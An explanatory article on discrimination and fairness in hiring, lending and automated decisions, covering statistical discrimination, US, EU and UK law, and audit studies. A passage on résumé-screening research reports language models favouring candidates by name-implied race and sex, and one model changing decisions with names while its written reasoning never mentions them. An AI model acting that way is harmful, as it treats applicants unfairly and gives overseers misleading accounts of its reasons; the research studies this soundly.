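# Non-discrimination and fairness as goals in human and automated decisions

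## Group membership, prediction and decisions about people

Non-discrimination and fairness are two standards for judging decisions about who gets a job, a loan, a university place or release on bail. Non-discrimination concerns particular traits, such as race, sex, religion, age or disability. A decision-maker breaches it by treating someone worse because of such a trait (direct discrimination), or by applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification (indirect discrimination). Fairness is broader and includes whether the reasons were relevant, who was harmed by mistakes, how the decision-maker reached the decision and whether the outcome was just. A decision can meet one standard and fail the other. Both standards apply to human and automated decisions, but legislators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom wrote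 most of the rules with human decision-makers in mind.

### Decisions as guesses

Many decisions about people depend on using observable information to predict something that can't yet be observed. An employer predicts how well an applicant will do the job, and a lender predicts whether a borrower will repay months or years later. Admissions officers predict which applicants will finish the degree, and a judge setting bail predicts whether a defendant will come back for trial.

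Patty and Penn (2022) describe this situation in general terms in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*. Each applicant has permissible traits (education, test scores, credit history) and sensitive traits (gender, race, marital status). The outcome is 1 if the applicant is qualified, or would repay, and 0 otherwise. The decision is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The decision-maker knows the traits but not the outcome. Hiring a qualified person or turning away an unqualified one counts as a success, and anything else counts as a failure.

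Inferring hidden traits from visible ones does not require a computer. The philosopher Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, calls it a universal strategy of rational expectation. For example, a person whom dogs have attacked several times comes to expect another attack. A scoring model makes the same kind of inference with explicit arithmetic. If people with more than two credit cards have had payment trouble more often than people with one or two, the model gives every holder of three cards a higher probability of insolvency. An experienced loan officer may hold the same view without writing it down. Both will be wrong about careful customers with three cards and reckless customers with one.

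The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait the decision-maker wants to predict, such as the share that would repay a loan. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that receives the benefit. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 10% of the women, to use Patty and Penn's figures, those are its selection rates, and nobody can infer the base rates from them alone. Lenders and employers have to estimate base rates from past cases, which are lopsided because a bank, for example, finds out whether people repay only when it has lent them money.

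### Protected characteristics and the origin of the lists

A protected characteristic is a trait that the law names as a forbidden ground for worse treatment. Sex is a protected characteristic but education is not, so an employer may normally prefer the applicant with the better degree. Legislatures wrote their lists of protected characteristics piecemeal, usually after long campaigns by the people concerned, rather than deriving them from a theory of discrimination.

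The best-known American list of protected characteristics comes from the *Civil Rights Act of 1964*, which President Johnson signed on 2 July of that year. A textbook chapter, *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, traces the Act to the Black civil rights movement and its fight against the segregation that Southern states had enforced for roughly 75 years. Title VII of the Act, reprinted in the University of Oregon's *CRA 1964 Title VII* (2021), forbids employers to discriminate because of "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". A last-minute amendment added sex to that list. Title II, which covers hotels, restaurants and other places open to the public, lists only race, colour, religion and national origin.

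In the early 1970s, lenders could still require a woman to reapply for credit when she married, usually in her husband's name. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 therefore initially prohibited discrimination based on sex and marital status, and Congress later added race, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance. Congress did not pass a general statute on disability until 1990.

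International law on discrimination developed in response to the Second World War. Tomuschat, in *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, an introductory note for the United Nations, describes a broad post-war consensus that national governments could not be trusted alone to protect their citizens, as the atrocities against particular ethnic groups had shown. The UN General Assembly adopted the covenant in December 1966, together with the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, and it entered into force in 1976. Article 26 obliges states to prohibit discrimination "on any ground such as race, colour, sex, language, religion", political opinion, national or social origin, property, birth or "other status". The words "such as" and "other status" leave the list open. Title VII has no such words, so adding a ground requires either an amendment or a court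 that reads an existing ground broadly, as the US Supreme Court did in 2020 when it held that the ban on sex discrimination covers sexual orientation and gender identity. The committee that monitors the covenant reads Article 26 as a general ban on discrimination in every field of life, a reading Tomuschat described in 2008 as still contested.

European legislators also added protected grounds a few at a time. A 1976 directive covered sex discrimination at work, and a June 2000 directive covered racial and ethnic origin. Five months later, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) added religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment. Its preamble cites human rights as well as more practical aims, such as a high level of employment and the free movement of persons. In Britain, Parliament legislated on race in 1965, sex in 1975 and disability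 in 1995, and merged these and later laws into the Equality Act 2010.

Hinsch objects to all such lists on the ground that history explains why a trait is listed but not what is wrong with discrimination. The historical explanation is circular, since it defines discrimination as the wrongful treatment of groups that have suffered discrimination. Much disadvantage also follows from things that most lists omit, such as educational record or lifestyle. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* defends the American list as "not arbitrary", on the ground that each entry has a documented history of exclusion. Hinsch's objection seems right against anyone who uses a list to define what makes discrimination wrong, but it is weaker against the lists as legislation, since a legislature has to start with the exclusions it knows about.

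### Statistical discrimination and prejudice

The obvious reason for a decision-maker to care about a protected characteristic is prejudice, which economists have modeled. Onuchic's 2022 survey of the field, *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, starts with Gary Becker, who in 1957 described employers with a distaste for employing Black workers. Such an employer values two equally productive people differently because of their race.

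In the early 1970s two other economists showed that unequal treatment can occur without distaste for a group. Arrow (1971) circulated *The Theory of Discrimination* as a working paper, and Edmund Phelps published his own version in 1972. They described what became known as statistical discrimination, which is judging a person by the average of a group because the average carries information, whether or not the person judging is hostile to the group.

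Phelps's model is short enough to work through. An employer wants to pay each worker what the worker will produce, but sees only a test result, which contains some error, and the worker's group. The best estimate is then a weighted average:

estimated productivity = w × test result + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w is the variance of productivity within the group, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test's error. It is close to 1 when the test is accurate and falls towards 0 when the test is poor, in which case the prediction depends mostly on the group average.

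Suppose that northerners average 60 and southerners 50, and that w is one half for both groups. If a northerner and a southerner both score 70, the employer estimates the northerner at 65 and the southerner at 60, and pays them accordingly. If the test had no error, w would be 1, the group average would drop out of the formula, and both would earn 70.

An employer who uses group membership only as information about productivity no longer needs it once each worker's productivity is visible. The prejudiced employer in Becker's model still pays southerners less. This difference clearly separates statistical discrimination from prejudice in theory, but the two are much harder to tell apart in a real office, where the same person may dislike a group and also have a statistic about it, and may cite the statistic when asked for reasons.

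Group membership can affect estimates even when group averages are the same. Suppose northerners and southerners both average 50, but the test is noisier for southerners, so the weight w on the test result is 0.8 for northerners and 0.5 for southerners. With a result of 70, the northerner's estimate is 66 and the southerner's is 60. With a result of 30, the estimates are 34 and 40. Strong southerners therefore tend to be paid less than equally strong northerners, and weak southerners more, while average pay is the same in both groups. Onuchic notes that Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain (1977) refused to call this case economic discrimination because average pay is equal.

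Arrow asked where a difference in averages comes from. In a later formal version by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury (1993), members of both groups are equally able to acquire a skill, and each person decides whether the training is worthwhile. Employers see only an imperfect sign of who has trained. If they expect few southerners to train, they discount a good result from a southerner. Southerners then gain less from training, so fewer of them train, and the employers' belief proves accurate partly because they acted on it. Beliefs can also be false, and Onuchic reviews a newer literature on evaluators who generalise from mistaken beliefs about group averages.

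Onuchic cites the sociologist András Tilcsik, who argued in 2021 that learning about statistical discrimination can lead people to see stereotypes as useful and acceptable. Onuchic replies that only some models of it present discrimination as an efficient response to poor information. In Arrow's model, discrimination is a coordination failure, and both employers and workers would do better without it. Patty and Penn add that the results are no less harmful when there is no animus. Hinsch gives an example in which an employer hesitates to promote women because they leave promising careers more often than men. An ambitious woman who never considered leaving therefore loses the post, whatever the employer's motive.

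Treating people differently because of their group membership is not necessarily wrong. For example, insurers charge young drivers more because young drivers as a group make more claims, and Hinsch notes that this does not count as unjustified age discrimination.

### A loan example

A lender receives 200 loan applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Group membership is a protected characteristic. The lender scores each applicant high or low without using group membership, and lends only to high scorers. Real lenders cannot know how many of the people they refused would have repaid, but this example includes those numbers.

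| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| High score: approved | 70 | 30 |
| High scorers who would repay | 56 | 24 |
| Low score: refused | 30 | 70 |
| Low scorers who would repay | 6 | 14 |
| Approval rate | 70% | 30% |

The selection rate is the approval rate. The base rate is the share of applicants who would repay, which is 62 of 100 in A and 38 of 100 in B. Unlike the lender in the table, a lender that had no score and knew only these base rates might approve everyone in A and refuse everyone in B. That would be the crudest form of statistical discrimination, and it would deny loans to 38 people who would have repaid.

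No one was refused because of group membership. If any of the 70 refused applicants in B had been in A, with nothing else changed, their score would still have been low and the lender would still have refused them. The lender also refused the 30 low scorers in A, and it lent to every high scorer in both groups.

The lender can defend the result as fair by saying that everyone faced the same rule and that the rule is sensible, since only 20 of the 100 low scorers would have repaid. An applicant from B can object that 14 people in that group would have repaid but were refused, against 6 in A. (Statistical criteria of fairness compare the rates of such mistakes across groups.) Whether the result is fair also depends heavily on why B's scores are lower. Perhaps banks refused to lend in B's neighbourhoods for decades, as American banks did under the practice called redlining, and B's families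 have fewer savings as a result. Or the score may count missed card payments but ignore rent paid on time, when most of B's members rent. Or B may consist of people in their twenties whose scores will rise within a few years. Most people would judge these cases differently, even though in each one the numbers in the table are the same and the lender refused nobody because of group membership.

That finding depends on what went into the score. A proxy is permitted information, such as a postcode, that partly or fully reveals group membership. Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, gives the example of a lending algorithm that ignores race but rejects applicants who attended a particular high school, which may correlate closely with race. If the lender had chosen the school to keep B out, it would be hard to argue that group membership played no part.

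Most cases are less clear. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* mentions postcode, income and prior arrest as variables that critics call proxies for race, and warns that the definition of a proxy is far from obvious. The score in the table shows the difficulty. Of the 100 high scorers, 80 would repay and 70 belong to A, so a lender who learns an applicant's score learns something about both repayment and group membership. If correlation with the group were enough to make a variable a proxy, almost any useful predictor would be one wherever base rates differ.

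The same two questions arise outside lending, as with Chicago's traffic cameras. Patty and Penn discuss a ProPublica investigation that found that in 2020 households in majority-Black postcodes received tickets at more than three times the rate of households in majority-white areas. There is little reason to think the cameras distinguish between drivers by race, and Patty and Penn suggest that the gap may come from differences in speed limits and driving conditions across the city. It is harder to say whether the fines are fair. The city defended the cameras as a way to reduce traffic deaths, and in 2017 Black residents of Chicago were twice as likely as white residents to die in a traffic accident.

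## Direct discrimination: worse treatment because of a protected characteristic

Direct discrimination has three elements: someone is treated worse, a comparable person is or would be treated better, and a protected characteristic causes the difference. The lender in the loan example did not discriminate directly, because it refused every low scorer in both groups. If it started approving low scorers from group A while still refusing those from group B, all 70 refused applicants in B would have a complaint, including the 56 who would not have repaid, because each would have got the loan as a member of A. The lender could not defend the new rule as good prediction, because one in five low scorers would repay in each group.

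### The legal definitions

American lawyers call direct discrimination "disparate treatment". Title VII forbids employers to reject or dismiss any individual, or to discriminate in pay or working conditions, "because of such individual's" race, sex or other listed characteristic.

Under the EU's two equality directives of 2000, direct discrimination occurs where one person "is treated less favourably than another is ..." in a comparable situation, on one of the listed grounds. A 2006 directive defines direct sex discrimination in the same way.

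In Britain, section 13 of the *Equality Act 2010* prohibits a decision-maker from treating someone, "because of a protected characteristic", less favourably than it "treats or would treat others". The section applies to nine protected characteristics.

Title VII refers to "such individual's" race or sex, while section 13 refers only to "a" protected characteristic, which need not belong to the victim. According to the explanatory notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, section 13 therefore covers an employee whose boss treats her worse because her son is disabled, and a man whom a landlord turns away in the mistaken belief that he is Muslim.

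### Worse treatment and comparable people

Refusing someone a job or loan is plainly worse treatment, but a smaller loss can be enough. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police department had moved a sergeant from an intelligence unit to uniformed work at the same rank and pay. The US Supreme Court held that she had to show that the transfer caused her some harm, but not that the harm was significant. Section 13 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 goes further on race and counts segregation itself as less favourable treatment, so an employer with racially separate canteens could not defend a claim by proving that they were equally good.

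Treatment can be called worse only when compared with how someone else is treated. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the Supreme Court took "discriminate against" to mean treating a person worse than others who are "similarly situated". The person used for comparison should match the claimant in everything that could properly affect the decision. If a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns £20,000 a year, she should be compared with a man who earns the same, because a loan to a richer man is little evidence of discrimination. Disputes about who is comparable are therefore often about which reasons were legitimate.

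Sometimes there is no real person to compare the claimant with. The words "would be treated" in the EU directives and "would treat others" in section 13 of the *Equality Act 2010* allow a court to ask how the employer would have treated a hypothetical person instead. Pregnancy is harder because there is no pregnant man to compare. In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that an employer who refuses to hire a woman because she is pregnant discriminates directly on the ground of sex, even if every other candidate was a woman. The Act's pregnancy provisions require no comparison and forbid treating a woman "unfavourably" because of her pregnancy.

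An employer may also treat Black men and white women well and treat only Black women badly. Parliament wrote section 14 of the Act to cover such combinations of two characteristics, but ministers had not brought it into force by April 2026.

### Causation and motive

Clayton County, Georgia, dismissed Gerald Bostock from his job as a child welfare advocate soon after he joined a gay softball league. His case reached the Supreme Court together with those of Donald Zarda, a gay skydiving instructor, and Aimee Stephens, a transgender woman who worked for a funeral home. Title VII does not mention sexual orientation or gender identity, so the employees had to show that their employers had dismissed them because of sex.

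The Court applied but-for causation, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test requires a judge to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have several such causes. If two cars collide because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, both errors are causes of the collision. Similarly, an employer who dismisses women for supporting the Yankees, but keeps male Yankees fans, dismisses the women because of sex, even though their support for the team is also a cause.

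The majority then considered two employees who are both attracted to men and differ only in sex. An employer that dismisses only the man for this attraction is dismissing him for something it accepts in the woman. He would have kept his job if he were a woman, so his sex is a but-for cause of his dismissal.

Krishnamurthi and Salib explain in *Bostock and Conceptual Causation* why this reasoning is open to dispute. The majority described Bostock as a man who is attracted to men, changed "man" to "woman", and left "attracted to men" alone. Someone could instead describe him as a homosexual man. Changing "man" to "woman" then produces a lesbian, whom the same employer would also dismiss, so sex seems to make no difference. Justice Alito argued in dissent that sexual orientation is a distinct characteristic that Title VII does not address.

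The majority replied that nobody can apply a rule against homosexual employees without taking account of sex. In its example, a model employee brings a wife, Susan, to the office party. Under such a rule, whether the employer dismisses that employee depends entirely on whether the employee is a man or a woman. This is a good answer on the facts, but it relies on an explanation of what homosexuality is. The Court could not have worked out from the but-for test alone which traits to hold fixed.

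The difficulty is greater with race. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* calls tests that change a single attribute brittle and warns that they may produce results less favourable to civil rights in other cases. If a court changes an applicant's race on paper but keeps the same school, address and work history, it leaves in place many of the ways race may have affected that person's chances.

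In 1991 Congress gave employees another, easier way to win under Title VII. They can show that a protected characteristic was a "motivating factor" in the employer's decision, even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. In that case, however, they cannot recover damages.

American courts require disparate treatment to be intentional, but an employer who deliberately relies on sex has discriminated whatever the motive, even if it had a business reason. The Supreme Court compared this to burning down a neighbour's house, which is arson even if the purpose is to improve the view. In *Manhart* (1978), a Los Angeles utility required women to pay more into the pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The utility lost, even though its statistic was correct and it had no hostility to women. Statistical discrimination on a protected ground is therefore direct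 discrimination in law.

European courts do not require a bad motive or an intention to discriminate. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but he had to pay 75 pence while she swam free. The council wanted to help people on low incomes, but the House of Lords held by three to two that it had discriminated against him because of his sex. In *Nagarajan* (1999), the Lords accepted that a person can discriminate unconsciously.

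To separate direct from indirect discrimination, judges in the United States look for an intention to treat people differently, whereas judges in Europe look for the ground of the decision, meaning the criterion or reason that in fact produced it. This difference could matter a good deal for automated decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, modelled on its past admissions files. The program marked down women and people from immigrant backgrounds, as the human selectors apparently had. Under section 13, a rejected applicant would need to show only that sex or ethnic origin was the reason for the low mark. An American plaintiff would also have to show that somebody at the school meant to use that trait, or at least knew that the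 program did.

### Who the ban protects

Everyone has a race and a sex, and the ban on direct discrimination protects men as well as women and white people as well as Black people. It also protects each person as an individual. The Supreme Court gives the example of an employer who dismisses Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. The employer may have treated men and women equally as groups, but each dismissal breaks the law.

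Five of the US federal courts of appeals nevertheless used to require plaintiffs from majority groups to prove more than others. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) describes the case that ended the practice. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked as an administrator for a state agency and applied for a management post. Her supervisors chose a lesbian woman for it, then demoted Ames to secretary and gave her old job to a gay man. The lower courts dismissed her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency was "that unusual employer who discriminates against the majority".

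On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. As PBS reported, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the statute gave judges "no room" to demand more of plaintiffs only because they belonged to a majority group. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the agency had discriminated against Ames.

The old rule made some sense as a matter of probability, if employers do discriminate against majorities less often. But it had judges treat individuals worse because of a generalisation about their group, which Title VII forbids employers to do. The same symmetry causes the legal trouble over race-conscious remedies.

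Some protections against direct discrimination cover only one group, because legislators were responding to a disadvantage that falls mostly on that group. Under section 13, a person without a disability cannot complain that an employer treated a disabled person better, and a man cannot complain about special treatment that a woman receives in connection with pregnancy or childbirth. The US statute on age discrimination at work protects only people aged 40 or over, and in 2004 the Supreme Court held that it allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones.

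### Exceptions

An employer usually cannot justify direct discrimination by showing that it had a good reason, but there are exceptions for jobs that require a particular trait. Title VII allows an employer to insist on a particular sex, religion or national origin when that is "reasonably necessary to the normal operation of that particular business", but has no such exception for race or colour. The EU directives require a "genuine and determining occupational requirement", a legitimate aim and a proportionate rule. British law has a similar test and extends it to race. A refuge for women who have fled violent men might rely on this test to hire only female counsellors.

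Courts read these exceptions narrowly. Johnson Controls, a battery manufacturer, barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, and said the policy protected unborn children. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1991 because fertile women could make batteries as well as anyone else. In 1977, however, the Court had let Alabama hire only men for guard jobs that involved close contact with inmates in its maximum-security men's prisons, which were violent and badly understaffed.

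Customers' preferences do not count as occupational requirements. When a French company dismissed a software engineer after a client objected to her headscarf, the European Court of Justice held in *Bougnaoui* (2017) that the client's wishes could not justify the dismissal. Otherwise, an employer could act on any prejudice its customers held.

Age is the largest exception. Section 13 allows anyone to treat people differently by age if the treatment is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", a defence that otherwise applies in British law mainly to indirect discrimination. The EU directive contains a similar provision. In the United States, credit rules let a lender include age, but not race or sex, in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that the system does not count age against applicants who are 62 or older.

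### How courts infer reasons

Employers rarely say openly that they treat people worse because of a protected characteristic, so courts usually have to infer the reason from the circumstances. One exception was the director of Feryn, a Belgian company that installed doors, who said publicly that he could not hire immigrants because customers would not want them in their homes. The European Court of Justice held in 2008 that his statement was direct discrimination, even though no rejected applicant had come forward.

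American courts often follow steps that the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), which the Congressional Research Service summarises. The plaintiff first shows that she has a protected trait, that she was qualified, that the employer treated her adversely, and that someone without the trait was treated better. The employer must then give a legitimate reason. Finally, the plaintiff can try to show that this reason is a pretext. Many rejections that involve no discrimination would pass the first step, because most qualified applicants for a popular job lose to someone else. The dispute is usually about pretext, for example whether the person hired had the same fault that the employer gave as its reason for rejecting the plaintiff.

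Justice Thomas, who agreed with the result in *Ames*, wrote separately that these steps have no basis in the text of Title VII and still confuse courts after fifty years. In late 2025, the Court declined to hear a direct challenge to them.

European claimants have an advantage at the second step. Under the EU directives and section 136 of the Equality Act, once the claimant has proved facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. An American employer only has to offer evidence of a lawful reason, and the plaintiff still has to persuade the court. An employer whose evidence is only as convincing as the claimant's therefore loses in Europe but wins in the United States.

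### Paired applications

Researchers can test employers directly by sending job applications that are equivalent except for the applicant's name. In the largest such study, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the biggest companies in the United States. They aimed to send eight applications to each of 125 entry-level vacancies per company, with each vacancy in a different county. Half the applications had distinctively Black names and half had distinctively white ones, and a computer assigned the other details at random.

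Companies contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth with the widest gaps accounted for nearly half of all the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and his colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a statistical standard under which they expected about 5% of the companies identified to be mistakes. Companies contacted men and women at about the same rate overall, but some favoured men and others favoured women.

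The random assignment makes this strong evidence that names affected decisions. It is weaker evidence about why, since some names also suggest a social class. The experiment also covers only the first phone call or email. It took close to a thousand applications to reach a conclusion about one company, and even then the result would not show why any particular applicant had heard nothing, because a recruiter cannot reread her résumé under a different name as if for the first time.

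A language model can discriminate directly. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave real information technology résumés to several then-current models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether to offer the candidate an interview. They changed only the names, to suggest that the candidate was Black or white and male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

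With simple prompts, the models treated the candidates almost identically. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12% in interview rates then appeared, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. With details from Meta, the three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6–9%. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason step by step before answering, and came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

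Other tests have found different patterns. In a large 2025 study, An and colleagues found that models scored women higher but Black men lower than comparable white men. Karvonen and Marks cite this study for its small gaps of 1–2%. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) found that models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines the résumé summaries that models write at an earlier stage of hiring. It links changes in evaluative wording that depend on the candidate's name to unstable hiring decisions.

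The direction and size of the gap depend on the model, the task and the wording of the prompt, so this finding does not show that language models favour any one group in general. The direction makes no legal difference for an employer. After *Ames*, a white man whom a model rejected because of his name has to meet the same standard of proof as anyone else.

### Whether algorithms are easier to investigate

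Karvonen and Marks also read the reasons the models gave. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when they ran it again with a different name on each, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A court would therefore have no more reason to rely on a model's explanation than on a manager's.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect than it is among human decision-makers, provided that the law requires firms to keep records of how they built them and open those records to scrutiny. People often don't know why they made a decision, and can produce respectable reasons afterwards. Someone who builds a screening algorithm has to choose an outcome to predict, a set of past cases to learn from and a list of permitted inputs, and each choice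 can leave a record. An investigator can examine those records and also test the finished model on pairs of applicants who differ in one respect. This test works even if nobody can follow the model's internal arithmetic, because it only requires comparing inputs with outputs.

Direct discrimination can be simple to detect. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) discusses a case against iTutor, a tutoring company. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the company's recruiting software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The commission's complaint described an applicant who was rejected, applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview. iTutor settled the case.

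That applicant was lucky that the software used a crude rule and answered quickly. Chien and colleagues searched legal databases and public records up to May 2025 and found only 15 American enforcement actions over discriminatory algorithms. They name barriers to information as one of the main practical problems for investigators. An American plaintiff normally gets access to a company's internal records only after a judge has found the complaint plausible, but the facts that would make it plausible may be in those records.

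Outsiders can test a publicly available model, as Karvonen and Marks did, but this is a poor substitute for access to an employer's system. They found that the same model looked fair with a short prompt and biased with a realistic one. An investigator therefore needs the employer's actual prompt, settings and candidates, which only the employer or its supplier can provide. Kleinberg and his colleagues made access a condition of their argument, so refusals do not refute it, but the advantage remains largely theoretical wherever the law lets companies refuse.

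In European discrimination cases, an employer's secrecy can count against it. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees of a Danish company could not tell how it set their wages, and women earned less than men on average. The European Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate. But in *Meister* (2012), the same court held that a rejected job applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else or on what criteria, although a national court may count a refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts pointing to discrimination.

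## Indirect discrimination: neutral rules with unequal effects

The lender in the loan example applied one cut-off to everyone, so the 70 applicants it refused from group B cannot complain of direct discrimination. They might still complain of indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call "disparate impact", because the cut-off excluded 70% of their group and only 30% of group A. A court could ask the lender to justify the cut-off, and the lender would lose if its reason was not good enough, or if another rule would have served it about as well and excluded fewer people from group B.

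### Duke Power's diploma requirement

The idea developed at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces Title VII. In the statute's early years, some employers used written tests that required good reading skills for jobs that involved little or no reading. As the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights explains in *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*, the agency therefore took the position that a test had to measure something the particular job required.

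The US Supreme Court recognized indirect discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had long reserved its better jobs for white workers. By the time of the case, anyone who wanted one of those jobs had to have a high-school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Far fewer Black workers could meet either requirement, largely because they had gone to inferior segregated schools. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

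The lower courts had found that Duke Power did not mean to discriminate, and the Supreme Court did not dispute this. The company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. But it had never studied whether the diploma or the test was related to the work. A vice president testified only that the requirements would generally improve the workforce. Employees who had met neither requirement were still doing the same jobs well.

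The Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees. Good intentions did not excuse requirements that acted as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and did not measure ability to do the job. Chief Justice Burger added that employers did not have to prefer less qualified people. They could keep using tests, but a test had to "measure the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract".

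### Showing that the rule causes a disadvantage

A claimant must first identify a practice and show that it disadvantages a protected group, and an unbalanced workforce alone is not enough. In *Wards Cove* (1989), nonwhite workers did most of the canning at an Alaskan salmon company, and white workers held most of the other jobs. The Supreme Court held that this comparison proved little, since the gap might have come from who applied or who had the skills. It also required the workers to identify the specific hiring practice that had kept them out. When Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it kept this requirement but made an exception for decision processes whose parts cannot be analysed separately. The exception could matter for a statistical model that combines hundreds of inputs.

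American officials use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to decide whether a difference is large enough to investigate. The EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of a disadvantage if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The guidelines cover employment, but the same arithmetic works for loans. Group B's approval rate was 30% and group A's was 70%, so group B's rate was about 43% of group A's, well below the 80% threshold. To satisfy the rule, the lender would have had to approve at least 56 applicants from group B.

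The rule is crude. If an employer hires two of four men and one of four women, the ratio is 0.5, but the gap is only one person and may be due to chance. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a test, the ratio of 0.92 easily satisfies the rule, although women fail five times as often. Courts therefore also ask how likely a gap that large would be by chance. In the loan example, that probability is less than one in a million.

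A ratio of 0.43 does not prove that the lender did anything wrong. A lender with perfect foresight, which lent to everyone who would repay and to nobody else, would approve 62 applicants in A and 38 in B. Its ratio would be 0.61, so it would fail the four-fifths rule simply because the groups' base rates differ so much. The ratio of 0.43 is still a reason to ask the lender for its justification, which might be good.

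European law has no numerical threshold. The EU directives ask whether a neutral rule would put a group at a "particular disadvantage", and section 19 of Britain's Equality Act uses the same phrase. In *Essop* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants do not have to explain why a rule disadvantages their group, as long as they can show that it does. The Home Office had required staff who wanted promotion to pass a general skills test. Ethnic-minority candidates passed at only about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The ruling helps people rejected by an opaque scoring system.

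An employer can be liable for a test that disproportionately excludes one group, even if its later decisions offset the effect. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion passed a written exam at about two-thirds of the white rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The US Supreme Court held, by five to four, that the Black candidates who had failed the exam could sue despite the overall result.

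### Justification and alternatives

Once the claimant has shown a disadvantage, the decision-maker has to justify the practice. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court weakened this step by requiring claimants to persuade the court that a practice was unjustified. Congress reversed that part of the decision in the *Civil Rights Act of 1991* and wrote the whole test into Title VII. An employer must now demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress did not define either phrase, and lawyers have argued about their meaning since.

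In the 1977 Alabama prison case, the Supreme Court let the state hire only men for some guard jobs but rejected its justification for a separate height and weight rule. Alabama required all guards to be at least five feet two inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded about 41% of women and under 1% of men. The state argued that guards had to be strong, but the Court said it could test for strength directly.

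If the employer justifies the practice, an American claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The Congressional Research Service, in *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall so that they can reach the shelves. The employer has a real reason for the rule, but it could buy step stools instead.

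The lender in the loan example could probably justify its score, since 80% of high scorers would repay and only 20% of low scorers would. The applicants from B would then need to identify an alternative. Suppose that the score ignores rent payments, and that rent records would identify the 20 low scorers who would repay. With these records, the lender could approve 14 more people in B and 6 more in A. Since all 20 would repay, the lender would have trouble justifying a refusal to use the records. The approval rates would then be 44% in B and 76% in A, a ratio of 0.58. That would still fail the four-fifths rule, but an alternative only has to reduce the disadvantage. Real alternatives are seldom this good, and finding one for a statistical model usually takes a deliberate search.

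In Europe, the decision-maker must have a legitimate aim, and the EU directives require the means to be "appropriate and necessary". Section 19 requires "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". European courts consider alternatives as part of this test, so the decision-maker has to show why a milder measure would not be enough, whereas in the United States the claimant has to prove that one would be. A European court can also reject a measure whose harm is out of proportion to what it achieves, even if no alternative would be equally effective.

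### Electricity meters in a Roma district

Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. In 1999 and 2000, her electricity supplier put all the district's meters on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts it put them at 1.7 metres, where customers could read them. Nikolova suspected that the company was overcharging her, but she could not read her meter to check. The company offered to send a lifting platform within three days to any customer who asked in writing.

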